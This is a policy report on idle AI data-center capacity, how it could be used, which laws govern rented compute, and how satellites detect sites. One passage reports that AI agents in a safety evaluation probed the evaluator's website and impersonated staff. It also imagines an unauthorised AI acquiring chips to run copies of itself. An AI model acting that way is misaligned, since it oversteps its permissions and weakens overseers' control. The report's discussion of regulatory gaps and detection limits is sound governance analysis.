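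None of these runs was large by the standards of 2026. At six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twentieth of 10^25. If the example city's 720 idle chips were H100s, they could do the same amount of computation in 19 days within a single building. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a common test of general knowledge, slightly better than the 65.6% of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the data and methods differed too much for a controlled comparison.

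The public record may understate what is possible, because volunteers and small companies ran the biggest projects. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of this kind used about a thousandth as much compute as the leading models of 2025. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, although neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B kept up that pace. Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet is probably feasible at the largest scale, but that these projects are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

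Epoch AI uses Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, as one guide to how much compute people might donate. At its peak, the project could have supplied about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. A government that owns hundreds of underused data centers would not have to recruit volunteers, and its chips would be in server halls with better connections than most homes have.

The idle chips would probably be of many kinds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of Google chip generations. The slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of variation, without hurting the result. The paper recommends the method for putting older chips to use. But all the chips came from Google and ran its software. Combining Huawei, Cambricon and Nvidia chips in one run would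 be much harder.

Developers who can choose still seem to prefer training at a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but Epoch AI expects companies to build much larger single data centers first.

### How much compute a leading model takes

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken less compute to train than outsiders thought. Most of the Claude models it released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Some of those models advanced the state of the art. In IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

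This makes idle capacity look more important. After every discount except the one for renting a single site, China's unused hours still come to about 1.7 × 10^26 operations a year, more than most of the 2026 Claude models took to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls the news bad for proposed agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish better training methods, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to make use of them. If a smaller cluster is big enough, inspectors have to watch many more places.

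Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models took more than 10^26. Nesov guesses that one of them, Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10^26, and that matching it with newer methods would still take about 10^26. These are personal estimates, but the point about "most" is sound, so the disclosure gives little information about what Anthropic's best models required.

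The cost of one training run also excludes the research behind it. At 40% of peak, 10^26 operations take about 69 million H100-hours, worth $190 million at the October index price of $2.74 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July through September 2026. A run of that size would cost about 2% of that, and Downing reports that most of Anthropic's compute goes to research and development. Someone with 10^26 operations of idle compute could do the final run but not the experiments Anthropic needed to learn how to do it. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a less experienced developer would probably need more compute to build an equally capable model.

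That advantage shrinks as methods spread. A developer who starts with a published method or a strong model that anyone can download can skip much of the research. This is one reason idle chips may be more useful for adapting and running existing models than for training new ones.

### Work that tolerates poor hardware

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned Covenant-72B for conversation on about 14.8 billion tokens, just over 1% of what the original training used. That takes roughly 6.4 × 10^21 operations, which two servers with 16 H100s between them could do in about 12 days. Almost any idle center could therefore do the job on its own.

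Some newer kinds of training also suit scattered machines. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that scored well. Generating the attempts takes a lot of computing, but each machine can work alone with a recent copy of the model and send back only text. INTELLECT-2, the largest run of this type that Epoch AI found, used more than 800 machines to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as learning from them.

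Serving an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, is easier still. Once requests are divided among the servers, each server can handle its share without exchanging data with the others. Serving moves a tiny amount of data compared with training. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference for enforcement, by limiting the outside connection of a group of chips so that it can answer questions but cannot take part efficiently in a larger training run.

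An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The compute for a large number of agents adds up quickly, but it doesn't have to be in one place. Suppose a tenant runs a 72-billion-parameter model on the example city's 720 idle chips, and that they are H100s. Each token takes two operations per parameter, or 144 billion. Writing text depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so assume that the chips reach only 10% of their peak:

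720 × 10^15 × 0.1 ÷ 144,000,000,000 = 500,000 tokens per second

If each agent writes 50 tokens per second continuously, the hall could run 10,000 agents at once. With chips that do a sixth as much useful work, it could run about 1,700. A tenant running agents could also start with one server and add others later, while a training run needs most of its chips from the beginning.

| Task | Chips it needs in one place | Slow links between sites | Unfamiliar chips |
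|---|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | Thousands, for months | A serious obstacle, though methods are improving | A major engineering project |
| Fine-tuning | Often one or two servers | No effect if one site can do the whole job | Manageable for popular models |
| Serving an open-weight model | Often one server | Little effect except delay | Easy once someone has adapted the model |
| Running many agents | Often one server per group | Little effect except delay | As for serving, but weak memory does more harm |

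Old chips may be less useful for running agents than their rated speed suggests. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its total computing speed grew 2.6 times. New chips have evidently improved faster at running agents than at arithmetic, so a data center full of older chips will fall behind sooner at running agents than at arithmetic.

Still, it is fairly clear that idle data centers are least suited to training models, the main focus of oversight proposals, and much better suited to work that a limit on training compute would not cover. For example, running many agents on an existing model adds nothing to that model's training compute.

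### Who would choose an idle center

Most customers with money can open an ordinary cloud account, so an idle center has to offer something better. Price alone is a weak reason to choose one, and access or secrecy would usually matter more. At $0.50 an hour instead of $2.74, the 69 million H100-hours for a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost $35 million instead of $190 million, but good H100s rarely rent for that little.

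**A sanctioned developer** has the most obvious need, because it may be unable to rent compute in the ordinary way. Chinese companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia without a license may turn to domestic centers. Chinese officials wouldn't consider this misuse, so the companies would have no reason to hide it from them. The US government might object only if the centers held chips that had reached China illegally. However, domestic centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips already have plenty of customers, so the idle capacity is generally of lower quality. A foreign neocloud that has lost its Chinese customers would be a more attractive supplier, but it would break the US rule if it rented large amounts of advanced compute to the developer without a license.

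**A state breaking an agreement** could gain the most from idle capacity. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government secretly violating a limit on large training runs might spread the work over many sites, and they consider a site with 5,000 chips large enough to matter. Renting abroad would leave contracts and payment records with foreign companies. The state's own underused centers already have buildings, power and staff, and it could use them without turning away customers who might complain. Unlike a private tenant, it could also order hundreds of centers to cooperate.

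Even so, a government might prefer a few big clusters to hundreds of small ones. Every additional site needs technicians, electricians and managers, who might notice something unusual or talk about it. Parshall makes the same point about hidden sites in general. No international agreement limiting training runs is in force, so no state could be violating one yet.

**Criminals** mostly need to run models, perhaps ones they have fine-tuned to remove safeguards, and a few servers would be enough for many purposes. They could rent those servers through a marketplace under a false name. A city-owned center would want a contract and might announce its new tenant publicly, so it would be of little use to them unless a broker arranged the deal. Someone with more money who wanted to train a model could also divide the work among several ordinary cloud providers, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI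 Compute* (2026) warns.

**An AI system acting without permission** would need chips to run copies of itself or other models. It could order them most easily from a service that takes online payments and never asks to meet the customer. A half-empty hall in western China would be much harder to order from, because somebody has to telephone the sales office. Chips that already have a tenant but do very little, like those in the Princeton cluster, might be more exposed, because an intruder with a valid login would not need a contract. AI agents sometimes overstep their instructions. Epoch AI reported three events in October 2026 in which agents taking part in an outside safety evaluation probed its website and impersonated staff. The agents accessed no private data, and the events did not involve idle chips.

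All four of these users are hypothetical. The case for each rests on incentives rather than a documented misuse of an idle center. Megaspeed is the closest to a real example, but American officials suspect it of letting sought-after Nvidia chips reach China, which is different from renting out a data hall that nobody wanted. It is not known whether anyone has secretly trained a model in an idle center. If the example city had rented its chips to a broker, its own records might not show whether this had happened there.

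## Which laws reach rented and resold compute

Laws on computing power apply when a chip crosses a border, a company from a restricted country gets access to it, a developer trains a large enough model, or somebody builds a data center. When a broker rents out 720 chips that have stood in the same hall for two years, none of these events may occur, at least as far as outsiders can tell. The chips and the building stay put, only the broker knows the client's nationality, and the client may want only to run existing models.

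### What sets off each kind of law

US export controls were designed for goods that move. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the tightening of controls on advanced chips to 2018. An exporter needs a license to ship the best AI chips to China, and so does any later owner who sells one to a Chinese buyer. The law therefore covers the used-server trade, but officials may not learn of a sale unless someone applies for a license or declares the shipment.

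In 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, concluded that its rules did not cover providing compute over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014 (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Under that interpretation, a Malaysian data center operator could legally import chips and rent them to a Chinese company that could not legally have bought them.

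A rule based on the customer's nationality can close that gap, but only if the landlord finds out who the customer is. Rules based on training compute don't require identifying the customer, because they put duties on whoever develops the model. They give the landlord no role and depend on the developer to count its training operations honestly.

Construction rules apply first. A planning office or power company will hear about a large data center long before it opens, when it has no tenants to ask about. Some duties continue after it opens. In the European Union, the operator of a data center with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for roughly 420 H100s with their share of the servers and network, has to report its energy use every year. These reports might show officials that an idle site has become busy, but not who is using it.

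### The US rule on remote access

The first American rule written specifically for rented AI compute took effect on November 19, 2026, adding section 744.24 to the export regulations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains in detail how the rule works.

The rule requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when the party doing so has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides a significant amount of compute to certain customers. It does not treat a cloud rental as an export. The customers that trigger the requirement are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under arms embargoes. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*,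 counts more than 20 countries on the list, including China, Iran and North Korea. The rule covers data centers anywhere outside the United States that serve these companies, although Johnson describes the affected data centers as being in the listed countries.

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids finding out. A landlord whose broker refuses to name the client therefore can't rely on ignorance if other facts point to a Chinese company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls for data centers and exporters to do "robust due diligence" on customers' direct and indirect owners. It also covers indirect access, so using a broker doesn't make the deal legal, though it may make the deal harder to discover.

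### What 12 million means in chips

Compute is "significant" above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so:

989 × 16 = 15,824

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

Newer chips reach the limit sooner. Nvidia's B200 can do about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000.

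| Chip | TPP per chip | Largest number at or below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |

TPP measures a chip's rated speed, so it doesn't change with how heavily the customer uses the chip. It also leaves out memory, so an H200 counts the same as an H100, although its extra memory makes it better at running large models.

Suppose the example city's data hall were in Johor instead of western China and held H100s. Its 960 chips would have a combined TPP of about 15.2 million, so renting all of them to a Chinese company would require a US license. The 720 chips without a paying tenant would total about 11.4 million, or 95% of the licensing threshold. A landlord with no other Chinese tenant could legally rent all 720 to a Chinese company without a license.

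Even that case is not entirely certain, because the rule's introduction refers to access for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. If a hall has three Chinese tenants with 300 H100s each, none of them exceeds the threshold alone but together they do, so a cautious landlord would count them together.

At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would take about 380 days to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. Renting them for a year would cost about $18 million at the October index price of $2.74 per GPU-hour. They could run roughly 10,000 AI agents at once, on the same assumptions as for the example city. A single site below the licensing threshold is therefore too small to train a leading model quickly, but it could still do a great deal of other work without a license.

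### Linked sites and new tenants

A landlord can't avoid the rule just by dividing a customer's chips between two of its buildings. The threshold also applies to "linked data centers," meaning separate sites whose network lets them pool machines, share jobs and replicate data so that they work as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might count them together, and whether to keep compute for Chinese customers separate from everyone else's.

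The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data center imports chips for an American customer and later rents them to a Chinese one, the change of use can count as a transfer within the country, which needs its own license. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get that license, even if they had no part in the original purchase. The provision also covers companies that bought their chips second-hand. It matters most for idle compute, because replacing a tenant changes how the chips are used.

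US export law often exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but reexporters can't use that exemption for equipment containing these chips if they know of a prohibited use.

Landlords that were above the threshold before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions." This is a serious threat to a landlord that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips. A landlord with aging chips, large debts and no plans to expand has less to lose, although the government could also put it on its trade blacklist, as it did with Megaspeed.

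The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications for rental licenses case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on sales. Under a rule from January 2026, BIS presumes it will refuse a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's operations outside China. The same company might therefore be allowed to rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy there. The practical difference between the two policies will depend on how many rental licenses BIS grants.

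### Recommendation systems and five more countries

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption could help ByteDance, which rents a lot of data center space in Southeast Asia and whose TikTok app depends on recommendations. But chips that rank videos can also train language models. To rely on the exemption safely, a landlord needs to know what its tenant is doing with the chips, and most landlords know only what the tenant tells them.

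Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a separate license, regardless of who will use them. The commerce secretary can add more countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company could therefore bring chips into Johor without this license, but it would still need the other license to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company.

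Officials could learn a lot from these reports about where new chips go in the five countries. They would learn less about chips that arrived before November 2026, some of which are in the halls that Chinese tenants may now leave. Under the rule, a country that tolerates evasion could also face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower standing in the export-control system.

### What remains outside the rule

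**Smaller sites** are the most obvious gap. A Chinese company would need about 2,100 H100s to reach 10^25 operations in four and a half months, the longest run that Parshall considers worthwhile. It could rent them from three unrelated landlords, each supplying fewer than 758, or from four if training across sites loses as much efficiency as Epoch AI found in published experiments. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would take about 28 sites without that loss, or roughly 60 with it. Four quiet rentals seem manageable, but 60 would be expensive to arrange and would give many people the chance to notice.

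BIS might argue that the four sites are linked because they all work on one model. The periodic exchanges in methods such as DiLoCo could fit a definition based on shared workloads and replicated data. But if the tenant links the sites with its own software, the landlords may not know about the link, and without that knowledge they would not need a license. A marketplace that rents out servers from many small owners raises the same problem on a larger scale.

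**Compute inside the United States** is also outside the rule. A Chinese company that rents a chip in a Virginia data center does not trigger controls on exports, reexports or transfers abroad, because the chip has not left the country. The provider would still have to obey sanctions and the rules on military and weapons uses. Two bills in Congress address this gap.

**Customers based elsewhere** can rent any amount. The rule does not target a criminal group in a country that is not on the list, or an American startup with an undisclosed backer. It also does not target a company in Singapore with some Chinese shareholders if its headquarters, and those of any ultimate parent, really are in Singapore. The conflicting accounts of who ran Megaspeed show how hard that can be to establish.

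**Chips without American technology** fall outside US jurisdiction, but there may be fewer of them than brand names suggest, because the US also claims authority over many foreign-made chips designed or produced with American software or tools. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking US export law for this reason. The warning might discourage a bank in Dubai from renting them, but it has no practical effect when a Chinese city rents them to a Chinese company, as is the case for most of the idle capacity in China.

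### The case for the threshold and against it

The rule's defenders can point out that data center operators already know what it measures. An operator can count the chips it has assigned to a customer and multiply by a published figure, without reading the customer's code or estimating how many operations a training run has used. A limit on chips also covers customers who only run models, which no training threshold does. The rule does not reach customers who want a few servers, so BIS can spend its time on the large ones.

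The threshold of 12 million TPP is about 130 times lower than the cluster size in the revoked US executive order and almost 50 times higher than the 16 H100s in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. BIS chose it to stop companies from training or running advanced models, but the public summary of its reasoning does not explain why it chose 12 million rather than 5 million or 50 million. As chips get faster, fewer of them will reach the threshold. That makes sense if officials want to cap a customer's total computing speed, but better training methods will let the customer do more with the same speed.

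Industry has until January 19, 2027, to comment. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites as the main issues for companies to raise. If a cloud provider automatically moves jobs between ten data centers to balance its load, BIS may count them as one, and separating the provider's Chinese customers may make the whole network less efficient.

The firm also objects to what it calls contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deployments. Landlords who rented to Chinese companies before November could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, so it matters to them whether BIS now considers those rentals lawful. The objection is strong because a company that followed the government's published position can reasonably claim that it shouldn't suffer for doing so.

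Others dislike how the rule was made. It was an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. Haste might explain some of the rule's ambiguity about linked sites and multiple tenants, which BIS can still correct in a final version.

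### Chips sold to China, with conditions

The US government eased its limits on selling chips to China itself while it was preparing to restrict rentals abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200 that have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes that month's rule and growing interest in Congress in restricting cloud access as mixed signals.

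The conditions are unusual because they extend to what happens inside a Chinese data center. The exporter has to show that:

- the recipient has know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep prohibited users, such as military ones, from getting remote access
- the facility is physically secure
- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample of each shipment
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau stay within half of what US customers have received

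The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who are based in, or whose parent companies are based in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries. A data center that rents out its chips may not pass model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to anyone not on the license unless BIS agrees.

If the example city had bought its chips this way, American officials would have a list of the tenants it expected. No other rule gives a foreign government that much information about who uses a Chinese computing center. But the list would cover only the users expected at the time of sale. If those customers never came and a broker offered to fill the hall, the main safeguard would be the city's KYC procedures, which the city would be applying to its only prospective customer. BIS can check the exporter's statements by "any methods it deems appropriate," but the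 rule does not give it a right to inspect a building in China.

The conditions also cover only chips exported from the United States under the new policy, so they exclude Nvidia chips that China imported before the controls, smuggled chips and all Chinese-made chips. Used H200s in third countries do not qualify either, because BIS still presumes it will deny licenses to reexport them to China. A neocloud in Malaysia that loses its Chinese tenants therefore cannot sell them its servers under the policy.

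### Chinese companies abroad

A Chinese company might try to get around the controls by buying chips through a subsidiary in another country. BIS has required a license for such sales since November 2023. In May 2025, BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. That rule had absorbed part of the older requirement, so many exporters became unsure whether they still needed a license.

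In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, BIS settled that the license requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, regardless of where the buyer operates. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), which summarized the guidance, advises exporters to trace each customer's ultimate owners. Under the guidance, genuine data center operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had until BIS told them otherwise.

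For six months after that, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to buy even one advanced chip but could generally rent thousands without a license. The November rule narrowed this difference, but it still exists below 758 H100s.

### Checks on cloud customers

The US government has tried for several years to make cloud providers identify their customers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for reports on foreign use of American cloud services. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under which US providers would verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on an order from Trump's first term, so the department could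 still have required them, but it does not seem to have done so. Members of Congress were still proposing such a requirement in mid-2026.

Congress has been even slower. Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that a 2024 bill on remote access passed the House of Representatives but died in the Senate without a vote. Its successor, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. A companion Senate bill has sponsors from both parties, but Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that the Senate must pass the measure and the president must sign it before it becomes law. It was evidently not in force by November, when BIS had to regulate remote access by controlling the chips.

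*House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) explains that BIS does not currently treat cloud services as exports. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control the service itself whenever a foreign person uses a controlled item remotely over a network. That includes access through a cloud computing service, according to eeNews Europe. BIS could then regulate a Chinese company's use of chips in Virginia without having to show that anyone had exported or transferred a chip knowing how the customer would use it. But the bill only gives BIS the authority, so officials would still have to write rules, choose a threshold and decide which customers to cover.

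The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on June 26, 2026, deals with American providers more directly, but descriptions of it differ. A bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), dated January 11, would require KYC rules so that cloud companies could determine whether certain foreign entities were training AI models in US data centers. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* describes the June bill the same way. But *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that it would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse, which is legally risky under existing privacy law.

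The bill may do both, since Moolenaar spoke of requiring companies to verify their users and the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) emphasizes tools for flagging suspicious behavior. The difference matters for idle compute because a voluntary system would get the fewest reports from the sellers most in need of money. A big cloud company with plenty of customers can afford to report a doubtful one, but a startup quietly subletting servers it no longer needs would lose the income that prompted it to sublet. It is also unclear whether a startup that sublets a few servers would count as a cloud computing company.

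Under know-your-customer (KYC) duties, a provider can verify that a customer is a registered company and still not know who funds it. Academic proposals for KYC schemes, and bills that would require chips to report their location, are meant to give officials other ways to check.

American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* questions how effective controls are as they spread from chips to chipmaking equipment, cloud services and finally AI systems. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Such a restriction can keep a customer from using the best models through a provider, but it gives the customer another reason to rent chips and run an open-weight model.

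### Laws that bind the developer

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any developer that puts such a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model.

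The EU's AI Act therefore covers a model trained in a half-empty data center in Inner Mongolia if its developer offers it in Europe. If the developer keeps the model in China, European officials have no right to be told about it. In either case, the landlord has no duty to report the training. Most fine-tuning also falls outside the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Lidin and colleagues used just over 1% of that amount to fine-tune Covenant-72B for conversation.

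California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law was written with companies like OpenAI and Google in mind, and an unknown group that rents idle chips through a broker is unlikely to reach either the compute or the revenue threshold.

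Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute also shows a weakness in a threshold of 10^26 operations. If California counts operations the same way, most of the company's 2026 models would not qualify as frontier models. Anthropic would still be covered if it trained even one model above the threshold, but a newcomer using equally efficient methods might never exceed it.

California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough compute to train a covered model. The requirement would have applied to clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. A hall with a thousand H100s has about one hundredth of that speed, so the bill would not have covered it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the law that passed a year later left out the requirement.

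### China's own rules

The Chinese government has the most direct authority over China's idle computing centers, but its rules for models are largely separate from its rules for data centers. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI-generated content to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt organizations that develop a model without offering it to the public, and none of their requirements depend on the amount of training compute. A company could therefore train a very large model for its own use and not have to register it under these measures.

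Data centers come under telecommunications, energy and planning rules. A company needs a license to sell data center services, and a large project has to pass an energy review before construction. The newer utilization tests are meant to prevent waste, but they might make secrecy worse in one respect, since a city that must show 50% utilization before it can build again has another reason to accept whatever tenant a broker brings.

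China has a form of KYC check. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to obtain customers' real identities when they provide internet access and certain other services, probably including data center hosting. The example city would then have to identify the company that signed the lease. If the broker signed, the broker's own papers would formally satisfy the rule, which doesn't clearly require the city to ask who will ultimately use the chips.

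Chinese police and security agencies have broad powers to demand records, so Beijing could learn much more about any tenant that interested it, but it would first need a reason to look, and those powers are not a rule that brings tenants to its attention. The national monitoring platform might help identify such tenants if it recorded customers as well as capacity, but public descriptions of it concern capacity and how that capacity is running.

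### The regimes compared

The two bills appear here as their texts and sponsors describe them, since neither is in force.

| Regime | Trigger | What officials learn | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chips go to, or change use in, a data center abroad that gives a Chinese or other listed customer more than 12 million TPP | The landlord, the customer and the size of the rental, if someone applies for a license | Rentals below about 758 H100s, unlinked sites, data centers in the US, customers based elsewhere |
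| US licenses for five more countries | Advanced chips enter Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | The buyer and destination, with monthly reports for exempt US companies | Chips that arrived earlier, and most later changes of tenant |
| US rule on H200 sales, January 2026 | An exporter applies to ship H200-class chips to China | The recipient, its KYC procedures and the remote users it expects | Older, smuggled and Chinese-made chips, and tenants who hide behind others |
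| US controls on Chinese companies abroad, confirmed May 2026 | A company with a Chinese parent obtains advanced chips anywhere | The buyer and its parent | Companies that rent instead of buying |
| Remote Access Security Act (bill) | A foreign person uses controlled chips over a network | Depends on rules that BIS would have to write | Depends on the same rules |
| Cloud Security Act (bill) | A foreign customer uses a US cloud provider to train AI | The customer's identity or suspected misuse | Foreign providers, and possibly private subleases |
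| EU AI Act | A developer passes 10^25 operations and offers the model in Europe | The developer and the model | The landlord, most fine-tuning, models kept outside Europe |
| California's frontier law | A developer passes 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer's safety plans and serious incidents | The landlord, smaller developers, efficient models below the threshold |
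| China's generative AI measures | A company offers an AI service to the public | The service and its algorithm | Models for private use, and the compute behind them |
| China's data center rules | A company builds a data center or sells its services | The site, its energy use and its capacity | What tenants run, and who stands behind a broker |

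## Finding idle or undeclared sites from outside

Most laws on compute depend on someone declaring a sale, a customer or a training run. An outsider who doubts the declarations can look for data centers directly by photographing them from space, studying their electricity use, searching public records or sending inspectors. These methods work fairly well for large, busy sites but much less well for idle ones, because most of the methods measure a data center's capacity rather than its activity.

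### Counting fans from space

Epoch AI runs the best-documented public search for large AI data centers. The group starts with news reports, permits and free satellite images that show newly cleared land, then buys sharper ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

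The cooling units also reveal the site's size. Analysts count them, estimate from their fans how much heat each can remove, and calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI then estimates how many chips of the most likely type that much power could run. Equipment specifications suggest that the cooling estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction. In practice, the results have been between 77% and 118% of reference values, although Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same data.

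On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Coverage is best in the United States and weak for sites under 100 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI has also used the method in China. Its *Huawei Horinger* lists Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW of IT power, with compute equal to about 81,000 H100s.

Small sites have little to photograph. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the visible signs fade as a site shrinks.

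| H100-equivalents | Steady power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very: only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same kind |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners, for a site that fits in a 12-meter container | Not at all: 43% of US commercial buildings have them |

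The best published detection rate comes from an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Still, the example city's 960 chips would need about 1.3 MW if they were H100s, which would put its hall in the range the classifier missed.

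### Fans that may not be turning

Rooftop chillers show how much heat a building can remove. A hall built for 1,000 chips has the same chillers whether it holds 1,000 chips, 100 or none. Without better information, Epoch AI assumes that a site contains about as much hardware as it can power and cool. That is reasonable for Google, which can fill a building as soon as it opens, but analysts who assume the same of an underused Chinese center could count thousands of chips that the owner never bought.

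Infrared images measure the heat a building gives off, so they might distinguish a busy hall from an idle one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes two limits of thermal satellites. Clouds block the view, and the public Landsat satellites have a thermal resolution of only 100 meters. A hall for 10,000 H100s can fit in about 2,000 square meters, a fifth of one Landsat pixel, so its heat blends with that of the parking lot and neighboring buildings. The newer HotSat-2 has a resolution of 3.5 meters, so the same hall would cover about 160 pixels and a hall for 1,000 chips about 16.

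Even a perfect thermal image cannot distinguish an empty hall from one full of switched-off chips, because both are cold. Repeated images could show a hall warming up, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to learn when a site has started operating. However, drones have to fly close to the building, and a government that wants to hide a site can bar them from its airspace.

### What reactivation would look like on a meter

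At 1.4 kW per chip, a thousand busy H100s draw about 1.4 MW. Published estimates range from 1 MW to 1.6 MW, largely because of different allowances for cooling. This load is small for a data center but large for most other buildings.

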